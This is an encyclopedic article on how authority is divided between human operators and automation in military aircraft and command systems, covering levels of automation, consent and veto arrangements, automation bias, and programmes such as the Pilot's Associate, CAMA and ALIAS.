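# Human-in-the-loop decision support and autonomous decision-making in military aircraft and command systems

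## How authority can be divided between operator and machine

Military aircraft, warships and command posts carry software that takes part in decisions people once made alone. Some of it only provides information, such as a map of nearby aircraft or a ranking of threats. Other software proposes an action and waits for approval, or acts but lets a person stop it. A few systems can take control away from their operator. Engineers and psychologists have studied how to divide work between people and machines since the 1950s, at first under the name *function allocation*. The subject is especially important to armed forces because these decisions include *weapons release*, the decision and command to fire or drop a weapon at a chosen target.

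A decision-support system helps a person choose, while an autonomous system chooses and acts within limits that people set beforehand. Most real systems fall somewhere between. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) report in *Meaningful Human Command* that researchers generally agree that autonomy is a spectrum. Yet the most cited definition of an autonomous weapon, from a US Defense Department directive, depends only on whether the system can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator.

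### One decision, five arrangements

Suppose a warship's radar picks up an aircraft 60 kilometres away. It is flying straight at the ship at 900 kilometres an hour and will be overhead in four minutes. The crew has not identified it, and its pilot has not answered two radio calls. The captain can fire a missile, call again or hold fire.

With *advice only*, the ship's combat system displays the aircraft's speed, height and course, and may add a label such as "probably hostile" or a recommendation to engage. The crew decides whether to follow any recommendation and must carry out every step towards a launch itself.

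Under *action by consent*, the system picks a missile, computes the intercept and readies the launcher, then displays a request for approval. It does not launch the missile until an officer approves, so not responding has the same effect as refusing, even if the officer is only busy, doubtful or looking at another screen.

Under *action unless vetoed*, the system displays a countdown of, say, twenty seconds and fires at the end of it unless someone presses a button. The preparation, the officer and the console may all be the same as under consent, but if the officer isn't paying attention, the missile is launched rather than held. If the officer needs thirty seconds to check an identification, a twenty-second countdown leaves too little time for an informed veto.

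An *override* occurs when either the operator or the machine takes control against what the other is doing. A system might block a launch the captain has ordered because the aircraft is inside a civil air corridor, or it might launch when the captain has chosen to hold fire. A person might override the machine by aborting a launch sequence. Designers can grant these powers separately, for instance by letting software block a shot the crew wants without letting it fire one the crew does not want.

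Finally, the *machine alone* may detect the aircraft, classify it and fire, and the crew may not know about the launch until they hear it. People still decided to switch the system on in that stretch of sea and set its rules for what counts as a threat, but they did so before anyone knew anything about this particular aircraft.

Military writers usually reduce these arrangements to three phrases. With a *human in the loop*, the machine cannot take a given action until a person approves it, which covers both advice and consent. A *human on the loop* watches the machine act by itself and can stop it, which is the veto case. A human *out of the loop* can neither approve the action nor stop it. These phrases do not describe overrides well, because a system that can block the captain's shot has a human in the loop for firing but not for blocking.

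### Ten levels and four stages

Research on remote-controlled undersea vehicles produced a finer vocabulary for dividing control between operator and machine. In the 1970s Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied how an operator at the surface could direct a manipulator arm through a computer. With one system in their laboratory, the operator could save a sequence of commands for taking a nut off a bolt and have the computer run it. The operator could take back control of the arm at any moment by pulling on the control stick. Neither "manual" nor "automatic" describes such a system, and Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten levels to cover the range between the two. Most later writers use a simplified wording that Sheridan published in 2000 with the psychologists Raja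 Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens.

| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Accepts or ignores it, and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion after approval | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Stops it or lets it run |
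| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Learns of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it | May or may not learn of it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Nothing |

Advice covers levels 2 to 4, consent is level 5 and veto is level 6. From level 7 upwards the machine acts on its own, and the levels differ mainly in what the person is told about it. Override has no level because the scale measures how much a person has handed over, on the assumption that person and machine are not working against each other. Sheridan's group had two other terms that come closer to describing override. Person and computer *share* control when both work on a task at once. They *trade* control when one gives the task to the other, and an override is a trade that one side did not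 agree to.

Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on which level to choose, though Sheridan and Verplank had never meant it to. McDaniel, at a US Air Force laboratory in Ohio, tried to provide such guidance for fighter cockpits, where digital avionics had given pilots new capabilities but also more work. In *Rules for Fighter Cockpit Automation*, McDaniel also used ten levels of delegation and argued that the higher levels suit functions that are highly reliable and of low criticality. Under that rule, a computer might retune a radio without being asked, while weapons release would stay near the bottom of the scale. The rule is sensible, but it gives no clear answer for functions that are both critical and too fast for a pilot, which make up much of air and missile defence.

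A single number also cannot describe a whole weapon system. In their 2000 paper, *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore graded four stages of a task separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. On the imaginary warship, the radar finds and follows aircraft by itself, so the first stage is highly automated. Software may then combine speed, height and transponder signals to identify an aircraft, or an operator may do so with a radio and a list of scheduled flights. The captain alone chooses whether to fire, which puts the third stage at level 1 or 2. After launch, the missile steers itself. When a gunner instead finds a target by eye, judges it and lets a fire-control computer time the shot, only the last stage is automated.

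The paper suggested that designers choose a level for each stage by asking first how it would affect the operator's workload, awareness and skill, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be. Grading the stages separately also reveals influence that a single grade would hide. A captain may be completely free to fire or hold fire, yet decide by looking at a screen where software has already coloured the aircraft red. Hepworth and colleagues similarly observe that a system that merges many sensor feeds into one common picture recommends nothing but still influences what commanders think, and so what they decide. They add that the same is true of any information a person receives. That seems right, and it means that influence alone is a poor test of lost authority. It matters more whether the captain can check the radar returns and radio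 calls that produced the red symbol in the time available.

The term "human in the loop" leaves most of the design open. It fits any of the first five levels, from a captain with binoculars to an officer approving dozens of machine-made requests an hour, and people generally apply it only to the choosing stage. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, argue that it is too weak a requirement to serve as a safeguard. In their account, a person has real authority only if authorised staff can reject an output without halting the work and can see which model, data and rules produced it. They also require that ambiguous or grave cases go automatically to a higher level of review and that no output trigger the use of force by itself.

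Wei and Shu worry about commercial suppliers as well as operators. A company that updates a model, or changes what the model will refuse to do, can alter the options on an officer's screen, and the officer is still accountable for the result. They therefore want the armed forces to own the software layer that routes tasks, applies limits and records approvals, and to be able to replace the supplier's model. Their argument is conceptual and has not been tested by experiment. Their ban on self-triggering outputs excludes veto arrangements and autonomous fire by definition, and defenders of fast-reacting weapons dispute that exclusion. The demands for rejection, visibility and escalation are more useful, because an officer who has a consent button but none of those three has very little authority.

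### How operators can misjudge a machine

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alert, without checking enough. It can lead to errors of commission, as when an officer fires on a track displayed as hostile that the radio log would have shown to be an airliner, and errors of omission, as when an officer overlooks a real attacker because no alarm sounded. Checking less is reasonable rather than lazy when a person has forty tracks to watch and an aid that is nearly always right, but the habit persists when the aid is wrong.

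*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when following it would give better results. The term comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, who attribute the tendency to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. They give the example of a driver who shrugs off a bad choice of route but stops trusting a navigation device that makes the same one. On this account, experience with a good aid can lead users to reject it, because every aid eventually errs and they will see it happen. Dietvorst and colleagues studied forecasts, such as how well a business student will do, which differ from a false alarm in a combat centre in many ways, including the stakes.

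*Loss of situation awareness* is a failure to keep track of what is going on, such as which aircraft are nearby, what they are doing and where they will be in a minute. People tend to lose track when they watch a machine carry out a task instead of doing it themselves, and they need time to catch up when they have to step in. Psychologists call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. The name is confusing because an operator who is out of the loop in this sense doesn't know what is happening but may still have full legal and technical authority to intervene. One remedy is to choose a middle level of automation so that the operator keeps a real share of the work, but this gives up some of the speed that justified using the machine.

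In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) traced such problems in industrial plants to the way designers treat the operator. Designers often regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to remove the operator from the system. But designers make errors too, and they leave the operator whatever they cannot work out how to automate, which is usually the abnormal case. Because the plant normally runs itself, the operator has had hardly any practice when a skilled, alert person is most needed. An operator with a veto over a weapon that almost never fires wrongly is in a similar position.

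### What a human check is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the operator actually checking the machine's alarms. A ship's radar follows 1,000 tracks, of which 20 are hostile. An automated aid raises an alarm for 95% of the hostile tracks and 5% of the other 980. It produces 19 true alarms and 49 false ones, so only 28% of its alarms are right.

The figure is low because attackers are rare. With the same aid, 83% of alarms would be right if 200 of the 1,000 tracks were hostile, but fewer than 4% would be right if only two were. A captain can therefore learn little about whether to believe the next alarm from a test report that gives only the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. A crew that learned to trust the aid in wartime can be badly misled by its alarms on a peacetime patrol.

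If an operator with independent information, such as radio contact or a schedule of civil flights, rejects 80% of the false alarms and mistakenly rejects 10% of the true ones, about 17 true alarms and 10 false ones remain. The share that is right rises to about 64%. The odds that an alarm is true start at 19 to 49 and improve by a factor of 4.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.2), because the operator passes 90% of the true alarms and 20% of the false ones.

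The value of the check depends entirely on that ratio. An operator who approves every alarm passes both kinds at the same rate, so the ratio is 1 and the figure stays at 28%. The figure also stays at 28% if the operator has only the aid's own display to go on and rejects half of all alarms at random, but this operator also lets half of the detected attackers through. Even with the good operator, the ship fails to engage three hostile tracks, whereas the aid by itself would have missed one.

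With the same numbers, consent and veto give identical results if the operator has time to examine every alarm. If time runs out when the operator has examined only half, the machine launches on the rest under veto but not under consent.

| Arrangement | Hostile tracks engaged | Other tracks engaged | Hostile tracks missed | Engagements that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone, or operator approves everything | 19 | 49 | 1 | 28% |
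| Consent or veto, operator checks every alarm | 17 | 10 | 3 | 64% |
| Consent, operator checks half | 9 | 5 | 11 | 64% |
| Veto, operator checks half | 18 | 29 | 2 | 38% |

When the crew is overloaded, a system that needs their consent to fire leaves 11 of 20 attackers unengaged, while one that fires unless they veto it shoots at 29 aircraft that meant no harm. Neither result is acceptable. The veto system is worse among airliners, where its mistaken shots would be a catastrophe, and the consent system is worse in a mass missile attack, where the missiles it leaves unengaged may sink the ship. These figures assume that alarms arrive at random and that the operator works equally well under pressure, which overstates how well the operator would perform.

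### The case for the person and the case for the machine

People who want a human to decide usually argue first that a human may know the context. A captain may know that an exercise ended an hour ago, that a neighbouring state's airliners often stray off course, or that the government is in talks it does not want to jeopardise. A radar processor receives little of this information. They also argue that a human can be held responsible. Australian doctrine, quoted by Hepworth and colleagues, lists responsibility, authority, decision-making, leadership and accountability as the elements of command. A navy can give a computer the authority to fire, and the computer can in some sense decide, but no court can hold it to account. Holding a person accountable for a death they had no real part in causing amounts to finding someone to blame.

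People who favor giving the machine more authority point to its speed and consistency. Software can follow hundreds of tracks at once, does not tire or panic, and applies the same threshold at any hour. A slow or frightened operator can also make fatal errors, by firing at the wrong aircraft or by failing to fire at the right one. Supporters therefore argue that the errors the whole crew makes with the machine should be compared with those it makes without it, and that a rule requiring human approval in every case must be justified like any other part of the design.

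In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a widely copied list of what people and machines each did better. It held that people were better at perceiving patterns, improvising, reasoning from particular cases and exercising judgement, while machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly and reasoning by deduction. The list described the machines of 1951, and software now matches or beats people at many of the perceptual tasks it assigned to them. Improvisation and judgement are harder to measure, which is partly why the debate over dividing authority now centres on them.

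Hepworth and colleagues object to "meaningful human control", a phrase long prominent in debates over autonomous weapons, because it presumes machines with little autonomy and people who supervise every move. They suggest that people could command capable machines the way military superiors already command human subordinates. Under what Western armies call *mission command*, superiors state the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and leave the method to whoever is on the spot. The analogy is attractive but fits less well where mission command relies on mutual trust, and they partly concede this by answering both yes and no on whether machines can meet several of its principles. A lieutenant who exceeds the commander's intent can explain why and face the consequences. With a machine, the commander has to exercise judgement beforehand, when setting the limits.

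How far that is tolerable depends heavily on how much time there is. In the four minutes before the unidentified aircraft arrives, the captain can try another radio frequency, ask a shore station about delayed flights and look at how the aircraft responds to a warning. The check is valuable because these steps can provide information the machine may not have. If the threat is instead a missile that comes over the horizon 25 kilometres away at 700 metres a second, the ship has about thirty-six seconds, and the crew will spend some of that time noticing it.

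## The Pilot's Associate and its helicopter successor

A fighter pilot may have as little time to react to a missile as that ship's crew, and must also fly the aircraft. In a two-seat aircraft, the second crew member can watch the radar, plan a new route or call out threats. A single-seat pilot does all of this alone. In the 1980s the US military began to develop software that could do part of the second crew member's job. Engineers came to call such software an *associate system*. It tracks the crew's goals, offers plans and takes on tasks that the crew has authorised.

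The Pilot's Associate was one of the first. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US armed forces, proposed it in 1983 as one of three military applications of a new computing programme. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, wanted applications that Congress would understand and pay for. Robert Kahn, who headed its computing office, doubted that it was sensible to promise specific products from such uncertain research. Cooper prevailed, and a US Air Force laboratory in Ohio did most of the detailed planning.

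In April 1987 Air Force representatives presented a paper on sharing work between a pilot and an "electronic crewmember", first in London and then in Swansea. Both audiences asked similar questions about whether the pilot is always in charge, whether a pilot and a computer are really a team, and why there should be a pilot at all. The discussions that followed led the American, British and German air forces to hold workshops in Ingolstadt, Germany, in 1988 and 1990. The papers from the 1990 workshop appeared in Wright Laboratory's *The Human-Electronic Crew* (1992). They record how designers and pilots wanted to divide authority at a time when the Pilot's Associate still ran only in simulators.

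### How the associate followed the pilot

Contractors started building the system in 1986. McDonnell Aircraft led the work on attacking ground targets, with $8.8 million from DARPA, and Lockheed led the work on air combat, with $13.2 million. Each company agreed to cover half the development costs because it expected an advantage in bidding for the Air Force's next fighter.

Lizza, Rouse and colleagues, who managed the programme for the Air Force or worked on it as contractors, described the main parts of the Lockheed version. If a missile battery's radar starts tracking the fighter just as a fuel valve sticks, a situation assessor combines sensor data to identify the battery and estimate the danger. A system-status assessor diagnoses the valve and works out how the fault affects the mission. A tactics planner handles the immediate threat, for example by proposing a turn and flares, while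 a mission planner looks for a new route that avoids the battery and leaves enough fuel to get home. The pilot-vehicle interface selects which results to display and when. A sixth program, the executive, coordinates the other five.

The interface also had to infer what the pilot was trying to do, because repeated questions would have added to the pilot's work. It used a *plan-goal graph*, a diagram in which goals and plans alternate from top to bottom. A goal such as surviving a missile sits above the plans that might achieve it, such as hiding behind a ridge or jamming the radar. Each plan has smaller goals beneath it, and the lowest plans lead to single actions, such as pushing the nose down.

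When the pilot acts, the software searches upwards from that action for a plan and a goal that would explain it. If it reaches a goal the pilot is already pursuing, it supports the plan, perhaps by displaying the height of the ridge. If it reaches only a new goal, the pilot may have changed plans. If it finds no path to a goal, the action may be a mistake.

But the same action can serve several goals. A pilot who descends may be hiding from a radar or starting an attack, and the software has to guess or wait for more evidence. Yadrick, Judge and Riley, who worked for McDonnell Douglas, the Air Force and Honeywell, also pointed out that a set of rules may always need one more rule to cover new circumstances. Some systems coped by making loose predictions and correcting them as the pilot acted. This made the systems expensive to build and hard to adapt to individual pilots. Yadrick and colleagues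 proposed estimating the pilot's likely tasks statistically, from facts such as the type of threat, its distance and the defences available. They suggested that a neural network might do this, but in 1990 they had not yet tested the idea properly.

The system was also too slow. In March 1988 Lockheed demonstrated its version in a cockpit simulation, where it dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan, advised on evasion and deployed flares. The computers needed 180 minutes to calculate a 30-minute flight. A more complicated demonstration in November 1989 also ran at about a sixth of real-time speed. The Air Force then paid for a version that would run in real time, but the programme ended in 1992 without putting an associate into service. Good Science Project credits the programme with useful lessons about making several expert systems work together. *A UAV Pilot's Associate*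 (2009) later proposed an associate for people who fly drones from thousands of miles away, and Forecast International's *AUSA 2025 and AI Piloting* (2025) treats current air-combat software as a new attempt at the idea.

### Authority granted in advance

The programme changed its position on who was in charge. In one early concept, the pilot was a systems manager who approved or rejected the software's recommendations. Lizza, Rouse and colleagues wrote that the programme had since reversed this approach, because people are poorly suited to monitoring machines and poorly motivated to do it. Bainbridge had made a similar point about industrial plants. The software would now monitor the pilot, who could go back to flying and fighting.

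The designers' first principle was that the pilot is in charge, but they defined approval broadly. A pilot could approve a plan explicitly, before take-off, or implicitly through later actions. A pilot could also ignore a plan, and the results of doing so were predictable. Before a flight, pilots used a program called the Mission Support Tool to set who would do which tasks at each stage. Another principle was that controlling the associate must take less effort than the associate saved.

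Implicit approval saves the pilot effort, but it makes the pilot's authority depend on how well the software infers intent. If a pilot dives to escape a missile and the software matches the dive to an attack plan, it may treat the attack as approved. Lizza and colleagues conceded that a pilot might not know who was responsible for what at any given time. They asked whether this confusion was tolerable and left the answer to later tests.

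Emerson and Reising, two of the workshop's organisers, gave an example of what they called implied consent. Several missiles approach, and the pilot sees one and turns violently to dodge it. Without waiting for permission, the software uses decoys and jamming against the others. Emerson and Reising reasoned that the pilot had given permission by accepting the mission and its rules. The software acts alone within limits the pilot accepted earlier, so this is not consent in the usual sense of approving a particular action. The reasoning is easy to defend for flares, which do little harm if released needlessly, but would be much harder to defend for a missile launch.

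Yadrick and colleagues preferred a small number of fixed levels, so that the pilot would always know what the system might do. At the "inactive" level, the system would monitor and plan without communicating with the pilot. In "standby", it would communicate only under conditions the pilot had chosen, such as meeting a threat. As an "advisor" it would offer plans, and as an "assistant" it would also carry out tasks the pilot had explicitly assigned. Only a full "associate" would take over further tasks by itself when it calculated that the pilot needed help. The pilot could select any level at any time, and a "panic button" would make the system return the aircraft to safe flight.

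They noted that pilots already accepted some automation of this kind. In the F-15 fighter, if a target moved from the right side of the aircraft to the left, the software transferred the lock from a missile on the right wing to one on the left. Pilots liked this because they would have done the same thing by hand. This is a fairly easy test of acceptance, because the pilot has already chosen the target and there is only one sensible way to continue. Pilots would have to accept much more at the full associate level, which also brings back the uncertainty about who is doing what that the fixed levels were meant to remove.

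### What eight test pilots would allow

Designers had proposed most of these schemes, so Hicks and Ross, of British Aerospace, interviewed eight of the company's test pilots, who together had about 31,400 hours in fast jets. They compared the pilots' answers with a published list of ten ways to divide a task. The answers varied sharply from task to task.

| Task | What the pilots would generally accept |
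|---|---|
| Pre-flight checks and engine start | The machine does them and reports only significant failures |
| Reconfiguring the aircraft after damage | The machine does it and immediately reports any loss of performance |
| Combining sensor data into one picture | The machine does it, if it has proved reliable and displays how sure it is |
| Jamming, decoys and other defensive aids | The machine acts and tells the pilot at the same time |
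| Flying an attack path | Most wanted advice only; some would let the machine fly after approval |
| Breaking away from a missile | The machine only prompts, for example with "break port" |
| Weapons release | The pilot does it |

Urgency alone did not determine which tasks the pilots would hand over. All eight opposed letting the software move the flight controls without warning, even to break away from a missile, when a human may be too slow. They mentioned system errors, enemy deception and the risk of injury from a sudden manoeuvre. Hicks and Ross thought these reasons did not fully explain the strength of the opposition. Pilots have since come to accept automatic recovery from dives.

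The pilots worried about deception throughout. An enemy can switch on a radar just to make an aircraft react, and a system that responds automatically would let the enemy control part of the aircraft's behaviour. Their "nightmare" was an aircraft that gave them plenty of clear but wrong tactical information.

The pilots also disliked reassigning tasks during a flight, which was central to the associate, because such changes would tend to come when the pilot was busiest and add to the confusion. They wanted to set the division of work on the ground and keep it. Although designers saw flexibility as the new software's main benefit, these pilots were prepared to give up some performance to know exactly what their aircraft would do. Hicks and Ross warned that eight experienced test pilots might be more cautious than pilots just joining squadrons, and that pilots' opinions could be wrong.

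The workshop did not settle the matter. One discussion group concluded that pilots could not always be in control, given what the systems would have to do, and that this was a question of policy as much as research. In another group, someone argued that the military chain of command had no relationship like that of an associate, but others disagreed. Members of the same group observed that human crews coordinate partly through gestures and glances, for which software had no equivalent.

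### Explanations, track records and trust

Everyone at the workshop agreed that pilots would switch off an associate they did not trust, but they disagreed about what would earn that trust. Grisoni and Howells believed that explanation and participation would. They had built a Sensor Advisor for submarine-hunting helicopters. It recommended which sensors to use and how, such as what type of sonar buoy to drop, where and at what depth. The crew kept all authority to act.

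Even so, Grisoni and Howells saw a danger in how such programs usually worked. The operator first has to enter whatever data the program asks for, then suddenly has to judge its answer, which is hard to do without having worked on the problem. Grisoni and Howells therefore let operators add information during the reasoning, displayed a short rationale for each recommendation and wrote the rules in terms that submarine hunters used themselves. Specialists could inspect the rules and test them in different situations. But the program sometimes had to shut users out to answer quickly enough, which limited the participation meant to build their trust.

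The test pilots in Hicks and Ross's interviews doubted that explanations would help much. They expected to trust a system once it had repeatedly "got it more right" than they had, and thought full acceptance would come when one generation of pilots passed the system's reputation on to the next. In the meantime they wanted to see some of the machine's reasoning, even though reading it might increase their workload. These views are partly compatible, because a pilot can use an explanation to judge one recommendation and a track record to judge how often such recommendations are right. But a track record from exercises may be a poor guide to how the system will perform against an enemy who is trying to deceive it.

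Riley tried to express the problem mathematically. He defined trust as the pilot's estimate of the probability that the machine's next decision will be correct, and self-confidence as the pilot's estimate of the same probability for his or her own. *Compliance* is the probability that the pilot hands the decision to the machine:

compliance = √((1 − self-confidence) × trust)

The accuracy of the pair is then the pilot's own accuracy, plus compliance multiplied by the difference between the machine's accuracy and the pilot's.

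In an invented example, the pilot is right 70% of the time and the machine 90%. If trust and self-confidence are both 0.8, compliance is 0.4 and the pair is right 78% of the time. If trust falls to 0.2 after a visible failure, compliance drops to 0.2 and the pair is right 74% of the time, although the machine may be as accurate as before. If the pilot then becomes overloaded and self-confidence falls to 0.4, compliance rises to about 0.35, even though trust is still 0.2. If self-confidence is 1, the pilot never uses the machine, however accurate it is.

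Riley also assumed that trust falls faster than it rises. He noted that others believed this but had not tested it; Dietvorst and colleagues later found a similar pattern with forecasting algorithms. The model was a set of hypotheses, with some arbitrary constants and no data from pilots. It is still useful because it separates trust from workload, which designers tend to combine. A pilot may hand over a task because they trust the machine or because they are too busy to do it themselves, and a record of how often pilots use the machine does not distinguish between these reasons.

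### The Army's version

The US Army adapted the idea for a future attack and scout helicopter with a crew of two. Its Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate was a five-year, $80 million research contract, the Army's largest research commitment at the time. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller, 1999) describes two layers of new technology in the helicopter. The first consisted of advanced sensors, communications and targeting equipment, each of which did one job. The second was the associate, which integrated this equipment. It merged the sensor data, assessed the battlefield and the state of the aircraft, and used six planners for routes, survival, communications, sensors, attack and reconnaissance. A further component, the Cockpit Information Manager, arranged the displays and assigned tasks.

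Before take-off, engineers loaded a network of the tasks the mission could involve, with the conditions that would start and finish each one. If the helicopter was flying to a reconnaissance area and its sensors detected an enemy vehicle, for example, the software automatically started a task called "actions on contact", in which the crew evaded, scanned the area and reported what it had found. Because no sensor on board could detect rifle fire, the software also monitored the crew's actions. If it detected evasive turns, radio calls and movement of the weapons, it compared the pattern with templates and inferred that the crew was responding to a threat.

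The map then replaces navigation symbols with threat symbols and zooms in on the danger. If the crew decides to attack, a page of weapons controls may replace the copilot's flight page. When a window pops up, the software tries to keep it from covering anything important.

Earlier associates mostly did not display their estimate of the crew's intent. The Army's designers gave each pilot's instrument panel four small illuminated buttons that displayed the current phase of the mission and the main tasks of the pilot, the copilot and the associate. If an entry was wrong, the pilot could press its button and enter a different task. This let either pilot catch a mistaken inference before it affected much else, provided he or she looked at the buttons.

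The crew also limited in advance what the machine could do by approving a list of permitted ways to divide the work for each task. A report of an enemy sighting, for example, might be a job for the copilot alone, for the machine with the copilot's final approval, or for the machine alone. If the crew had left the last option off the list, the machine could not send the report by itself, however busy they were. If they had allowed all three, it chose among them by weighing the crew's stated preferences against factors such as workload, so it might need the copilot's approval for one report and send the next on its own.

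This answers the question from 1987 more precisely than a single rule that the pilot is in charge. Before the flight, the crew sets limits on how far its authority over each task can shift, and the software adjusts it within those limits during the flight. A crew could use the limits to keep weapons release entirely to itself. The remaining difficulty is that permissions that seem sensible in the briefing room may be wrong an hour later.

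### The 1998 simulator trial

Boeing tested the system in Mesa, Arizona, in February and March 1998. Eight pilots trained and flew in four fixed crews, and each had about 25 hours of preparation in the classroom and simulator. The simulator had a full cockpit and a dome for the outside view, and other people played the wingmen, artillery and command post. Each crew flew fourteen short scenarios and four full missions of up to 90 minutes each.

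The crew flew half of the flights with the advanced equipment alone and half with the same equipment plus the associate, so any difference came from the associate and not from better sensors. The testers also varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition.

After the full missions, the pilots rated their workload on a standard questionnaire. The average score was 57 points without the associate and 46 with it, a statistically significant reduction of about a fifth. The largest drop was in time pressure, from 62 to 46. Pilots also rated themselves more effective at the main parts of the mission with the associate, by an average of just over half a point on a five-point scale. But their answers to the workload questionnaire's question about their own performance did not differ significantly. Miller suggested that the pilots may have judged themselves against what they should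 have achieved with the equipment they had.

The pilots also rated how the interface chose pages, chose symbols, placed windows and adjusted the map. Three of these four behaviours reached the acceptance mark of 3.5 out of 5 that the testers had set beforehand. Pilots reported correcting the software somewhere between "seldom" and "now and then".

The pilots tolerated imperfect intent inference. They reported that the software "frequently" recognised when they were reacting to a threat, with an average rating of 4.15, but that it occasionally switched to threat displays when they intended to fly on. They rated the four intent buttons between 4.0 and 4.4 for usefulness. Miller thought the buttons and the system's predictable behaviour might explain why pilots forgave its mistakes. That is plausible, but the trial did not include a version without the buttons for comparison.

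The eight pilots could switch off any of the interface behaviours before or during the full missions, but they all left everything on. This is better evidence than a favourable rating, because a pilot who found the changing displays intolerable could have stopped them. However, the pilots knew they were there to evaluate the system and faced no real danger, which weakens the evidence.

Eight pilots is also a small sample, and the people who reported the results worked for Honeywell and Boeing, which were developing the system. They published the pilots' ratings while still analysing objective measurements of the crews' performance, which Miller left for a later paper. The ratings alone do not establish that crews with the associate found more targets, made fewer mistakes or survived more often.

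The largest gap in the testing concerns the machine's authority to act. Time and money ran short, so the simulator left out the software that assigned tasks to the crew or the machine. The simulator could also infer the crew's intent for only one task, responding to contact with the enemy. The pilots therefore showed only that they would accept a machine that rearranged their screens. Nobody tested how they would react when it sent a report without asking, or whether they would remember what they had allowed it to do.

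### German, French and British designs

Germany developed the Crew Assistant Military Aircraft (CAMA) for transport crews who fly low through defended areas. When the crew departs from the expected flight path, CAMA classifies the deviation as mistaken or intentional. It warns the crew about a mistake and suggests a correction. If it classifies the deviation as intentional, it changes its plan to match. The crew can accept, modify or reject the routes it proposes.

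The same university group in Munich had worked out how to make this distinction in an earlier assistant for civil aircraft. Wittig and Onken explained the method in AGARD's *Combat Automation for Airborne Weapon Systems* (1993), the proceedings of a NATO symposium. The software gives each possible intention a *certainty factor* from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). For example, if a thunderstorm lies ahead on the current leg of the route, then before the pilot does anything, the software assigns 0.3 to flying around the storm, and −0.3 each to flying into it and to heading for a new waypoint.

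The pilot then makes a normal turn and holds the new heading. In Wittig and Onken's example, each observation counts 0.8 in favour of a detour, so their average is also 0.8. The software combines this with the starting value:

0.3 + (1 − 0.3) × 0.8 = 0.86

If the pilot had turned and then immediately returned to the original course, the second observation would have counted as −0.8. The average would have been zero, and the certainty of a detour would have stayed at 0.3.

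To tell whether a deviation is deliberate, the software alerts the crew and waits. If the crew does not correct the deviation within a certain time, the software treats it as deliberate. But an overloaded or disoriented pilot may also fail to respond, so Wittig and Onken had the software go back to treating the deviation as an error if it could find no plausible intention or if the aircraft passed a danger limit. In their first small simulator tests, the software identified the pilot's intention every time, but they covered only a few situations, such as avoiding a storm and breaking off a landing.

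*Pilot's assistant in tactical transport missions* (Lenz and Onken, 2000) reports that ten German air force pilots each flew three simulated missions with CAMA in 1997 and 1998, passing missile sites and receiving changed orders. The pilots judged that CAMA improved safety, efficiency and the chance of survival. Lenz and Onken's group then tested it aboard a research aircraft in March 2000. The evidence was again mainly pilots' opinions, though a separate study recorded their eye movements.

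France's Electronic Copilot, a project of the aircraft maker Dassault, had less authority than either American associate. Amalberti and Champigneux wrote that it would only propose decisions or present information, and that the pilot would be free to refuse. Their studies of fighter pilots nevertheless showed that a display can strongly influence someone who is free to ignore it. After a radar threat forced pilots off their planned route near the target, novices followed the guidance display, which always gave the direct heading to the target. Experts ignored it for ten to thirty seconds to return to the planned line of approach, which was the better option.

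Researchers in Britain later developed Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks (PACT), which let the pilot set one of six levels of computer authority for each task. At the lowest level, the pilot works without help. At the next four, the computer advises on request, advises without being asked, acts once the pilot authorises it, or acts unless the pilot revokes the action. At the highest level, the task is fully automatic. A pilot could make the release of flares automatic and keep weapons release fully manual. This fits the task-by-task preferences of Hicks and Ross's test pilots, except that PACT also let pilots change the levels in flight, which those pilots had wanted to avoid.

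Other researchers have kept trying to adapt help to the pilot's condition. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) describes a system that uses light sensors on the head to estimate the load on a pilot's memory, perception and attention. The system then changes the content of its guidance and whether the pilot sees or hears it, but it does not take over tasks. Eight pilots tried it on pre-flight procedures in virtual reality, under conditions very different from combat.

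### ALIAS: stating the intention instead of inferring it

DARPA returned to helicopters with the Aircrew Labor In-Cockpit Automation System (ALIAS), which adds automated flight to existing aircraft. An associate mostly leaves the flying to the pilot and tries to infer what the pilot wants. With ALIAS, the pilot uses hand controllers or a tablet to specify what the aircraft should do, and the software flies it. This avoids much of the guessing about intent, but the pilot has to take the time to give the instruction.

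In October 2018 an Army pilot demonstrated the system at Fort Eustis, Virginia. According to I-Connect007's *U.S. Army Tests DARPA Autonomous Flight System, Pursuing Integration with Black Hawk*, the pilot had first used the tablet only three days earlier. The helicopter adjusted its landing to avoid a vehicle and later hovered almost motionless for several minutes. Graham Drozeski, who managed the programme for DARPA, argued that handing over demanding tasks such as hovering in wind lets pilots concentrate on the mission. Designers of the Pilot's Associate had made the same argument about planning and monitoring.

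In 1990, Lizza and colleagues expected that a mature associate would be able to take over from a disabled pilot, which could make the aircraft autonomous. ALIAS reached autonomy by automating the flying first. In February 2022, DARPA and the manufacturer Sikorsky flew a Black Hawk helicopter at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, with nobody on board. In October 2024, DARPA gave Sikorsky a contract to install the system in an experimental Black Hawk for the Army, which wanted to study flights with two pilots, one or none. These flights tested whether software could fly the helicopter safely, not whether it should choose a target or fire a weapon.

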